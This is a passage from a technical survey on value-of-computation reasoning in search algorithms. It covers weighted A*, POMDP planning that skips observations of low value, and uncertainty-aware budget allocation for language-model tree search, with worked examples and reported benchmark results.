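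### Weighted A* from the value of expanding a node

In route finding and puzzle solving, a program usually searches for the lowest-cost path to a goal. Each node $n$ at the edge of the search has a known cost $g(n)$ of reaching it and an estimated remaining cost $h(n)$. The A\* algorithm always expands the node with the lowest $g + h$. Weighted A\* uses $g + wh$ with a weight $w$ above 1, which usually finds a solution sooner, and greedy best-first search uses $h$ alone.

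Tuisov shows that all three orderings maximise an approximate value of computation. Suppose that the best solution found so far costs $U$ and that the best solution through node $n$ costs $X_n$. Finding out $X_n$ saves $U - X_n$ if that is positive and nothing otherwise, so its value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(U - X_n,\, 0)\right]$$

Now suppose that $X_n = g(n) + w\,h(n) + \varepsilon_n$, where the error $\varepsilon_n$ has the same distribution for every node. The expected saving then depends on the node only through $g + wh$ and never increases with that sum, so the node with the lowest $g + wh$ has the highest value. Setting $w = 1$ gives A\*, and a higher weight is appropriate if $h$ tends to understate differences in the remaining cost. As $w$ grows without limit, the order approaches that of greedy search.

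For example, suppose the best known route takes 60 minutes, and errors are 10 minutes either way with equal probability.

| Node | $g$ | $h$ | Expected saving, $w=1$ | Expected saving, $w=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 25 | 15 | 6.25 |
| Q | 35 | 12 | 13 | 8.5 |

A\* expands P, and weighted A\* with $w = 1.5$ expands Q.

The derivation needs four assumptions.

- The program already has a solution to improve on.
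- Expanding a node reveals the cost of the best solution through it. In reality one expansion reveals only the next nodes, and most of its value lies in the expansions it makes possible.
- Errors have the same distribution everywhere.
- Every expansion costs the same. Otherwise the program would have to subtract different costs, which can change the order.

Under the third assumption, the ranking does not depend on uncertainty. Suppose that, with $w = 1.5$, Q's error is 2 minutes either way and P's is 30. The expected saving is then 7 minutes for Q and 16.25 for P, so the program should expand P, but weighted A\* still chooses Q.

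Tuisov also separates this result from the classical reason for using A\*. If $h$ never overestimates, $g + h$ is a lower bound on the cost of any solution through the node, so once no open node has a bound below $U$, the program's solution is optimal and the search can stop. With $w$ above 1, the score is generally not a lower bound. The derivation doesn't cover how good the final solution is or when to stop, and Tuisov reports no experiments on it.

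### Ignoring observations that are not worth planning for

The planner sometimes cannot see the state of the world. A robot tracking a moving target, for example, has only noisy sensor readings and must plan for every reading it might receive. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations, there are $(|A||O|)^d$ histories at depth $d$.

*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) reduces this number by planning for observations only where they matter. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) Its value of information is the value of a plan that reacts to observations minus the value of one that does not. The planner uses this difference to run fewer simulations, but it measures what an observation in the world is worth to the agent, not what a simulation is worth to the planner.

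In the ferry problem, a driver who will see the traffic can expect 0.80 from the motorway. One who must decide in advance whether to stay on or turn off can expect 0.74, by staying on, so seeing the traffic is worth 0.06. The planner ignores an observation if the loss is at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the value expected with the observation. With $\kappa = 0.1$ the limit is 0.08, so the planner plans for the motorway without considering the traffic. With $\kappa = 0.05$ the limit is 0.04, so it considers both cases.

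This test can change the decision. If the hill road were worth 0.77, the planner with $\kappa = 0.1$ would compare 0.77 with 0.74 and take the hill road, losing 0.03. Laouar and colleagues prove that the total loss over $d$ steps is at most

$$\kappa\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a long horizon, a tolerance of 1% per step allows a total loss of up to 20% of the largest possible value.

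The search program VOIMCP gives each action two versions, one that branches on the observation and one that does not. It subtracts a fraction $\kappa$ from the estimated value of the branching version and then chooses with a UCT-style rule. In its theoretical form, its estimate of the root's value approaches the target at a rate of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and it reaches the true optimum if $\kappa$ shrinks during the search.

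Laouar and colleagues tested VOIMCP on three simulated robot tasks: following a target, sampling rocks, and chasing a target with laser range readings. The chasing task has about 1.5 million possible observations. They used 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision and 1,000 trials. VOIMCP earned the highest average reward in all three tasks and searched deeper than every planner that branched on observations.

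A planner with a bonus for high-entropy observations came last every time, seeking out surprising readings that had no bearing on the reward. A planner that ignored every observation did better than the standard method at rock sampling, because the standard method spread its simulations over too many branches. The authors expect their method to do worse where observations are valuable but a short search doesn't reveal their value. They also compare planners by number of simulations, so the results don't account for differences in computing time.

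### Searching over a language model's reasoning

A language model can solve a problem by writing out steps, and a search program can treat each partial solution as a node and several possible next steps as its branches. The model must generate text for each expansion, which takes far more computation than a simulated game. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* that much of this text is redundant. When they sampled many continuations from the same partial solution to a school mathematics problem, most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction. Continuations that were more alike reached fewer different answers.

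The method measures how much the candidate next steps differ. It represents each step by a vector $e_i$ taken from inside the model and averages $1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$ over all pairs. If this average is below a threshold, the program keeps only the two candidates ranked highest by its usual value estimate and gives each two children instead of four. Otherwise it searches as usual. The value estimate comes from the model's own confidence or from a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps.

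The table shows the effect on Monte Carlo tree search guided by the model's confidence. The problem sets are GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder competition problems) and AIME24 (a competition with 30 problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points).

| Model | Problems | Accuracy before and after | Thousands of tokens before and after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 90.1%, 90.5% | 8.2, 5.4 | 34% |
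| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 61.4%, 61.4% | 21.7, 11.0 | 49% |
| Llama3.1-8B | AIME24 | 7.8%, 6.1% | 53.1, 19.0 | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 98%, 99% | 48.5, 7.0 | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 88%, 89% | 134.5, 14.1 | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME24 | 26.7%, 23.3% | 62.8, 43.5 | 31% |

Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, saved less, 10% to 42%. With Llama, its accuracy fell slightly in five of six comparisons. With GPT-4o, where the program could not access the model's internal vectors, Huang and colleagues used the spread of the grading model's scores instead and saved 25% to 48%.

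The score measures only uncertainty. Candidate steps with nearly identical wording can differ in one number that decides the answer, and very different steps can lead to the same answer. Huang and colleagues support their rule with a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the model's remaining uncertainty about its own answer after the next step. If similar steps leave similar amounts of uncertainty, fewer samples are needed when the candidates are more alike. With ten possible answers, an error of up to 0.5 nats and 90% confidence, the bound is about 9 samples when the candidates are identical and 41 at most. The method uses two and four children, so the bound supports the direction of the rule but not its specific numbers. The bound also doesn't address whether the model's answer is correct.

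Training can use a score that is closer to decision value. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with the chain's length. They trained models on their own highest-scoring chains, and the trained models wrote 20% to 37% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. The score is a value of computation in the original sense, the improvement in the final choice minus a penalty for computation, but calculating it requires the correct answer, so it is available only in training.

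Later methods mostly act during the search. Huang and colleagues list several, including merging equivalent steps, moving samples from one line of reasoning to another, and branching only where the model is uncertain.

### When a cheap rule is enough

The main argument for the simpler rules is speed. Under a smooth prior, Bayesian simple regret falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. If computing the value of computation to choose a simulation takes as long as running it, the planner runs half as many simulations in the same time. To break even, it must therefore have half the regret of a simpler rule at equal numbers of simulations. A program that plays out a board game in a fraction of a millisecond will rarely gain that much from choosing its simulations better.

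Language-model search is slow enough that computing explicit values would add little time. With Qwen3-32B, the full tree search took about 3,030 seconds per MATH-500 problem for 100 rounds, so spending a whole second choosing the computation for each round would add about 3%. Yet the published scores mostly measure uncertainty, because the search program has no good model of how a new line of reasoning would change its final answer.

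The rules that take little compute also need no prior. On any fixed problem that meets their assumptions, budget allocation, Successive Rejects and the variance rule all become reliable as the number of simulations grows, whereas a value calculated from a wrong prior can mislead the planner. But that reliability helps little when the planner has only a few hundred simulations. A reasonable prior helps most in that range, which is also where budget allocation most clearly outperformed UCT.

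Correlated leaves are the best reason to compute the value of computation explicitly. Every rule in this section that simulates actions or replies treats their results as independent, so it spends as much computation on the second of two nearly identical branches as on the first. Huang and colleagues save tokens by detecting such duplicates with a similarity score. A planner with a joint belief over the leaves would get the same saving from the value of computation itself, because a result it can already predict is unlikely to change its choice.

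Tests of budget allocation, Successive Rejects and the variance rule compared them with UCT, uniform sampling and one another. None included a planner that calculates the value of each simulation, so it remains unclear how much performance a planner loses by using these rules when each simulation takes a lot of computation.
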